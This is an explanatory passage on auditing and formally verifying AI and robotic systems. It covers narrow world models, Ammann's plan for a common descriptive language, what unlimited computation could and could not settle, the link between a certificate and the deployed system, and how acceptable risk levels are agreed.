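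An audit of one narrow property may need only a small part of the world model. The braking rule, for example, uses only two speeds and a distance, so the positions of the other objects don't matter. Ammann's plan is much broader and seeks a common language for describing continuous, random and open-ended behaviour, including that of neural networks. Such a language would let people state these problems, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the calculation needed to solve them.

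With unlimited computing power, an auditor could check every state of the house over any fixed period, derive the behaviour of its materials from known physics, and add up all the theories on Bengio's list. Some questions about agents that can't see the whole state would still have no general algorithm, but a time limit removes that problem.

More computation would not reveal where a child has left a toy, how a particular person will react to a message, or a true theory missing from the list. Filling those gaps requires measurement and experiment. A computer also cannot prove that the system in use is the one the certificate describes unless somebody has secured the link between them, which Ammann's plan leaves to further research.

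A verifier can prove that a delivery robot injures at most one person in ten million trips, but it cannot calculate whether that risk is acceptable. That depends on who benefits from the deliveries and who is put at risk on the pavement. ARIA has asked social scientists to study how those groups could agree on a limit.
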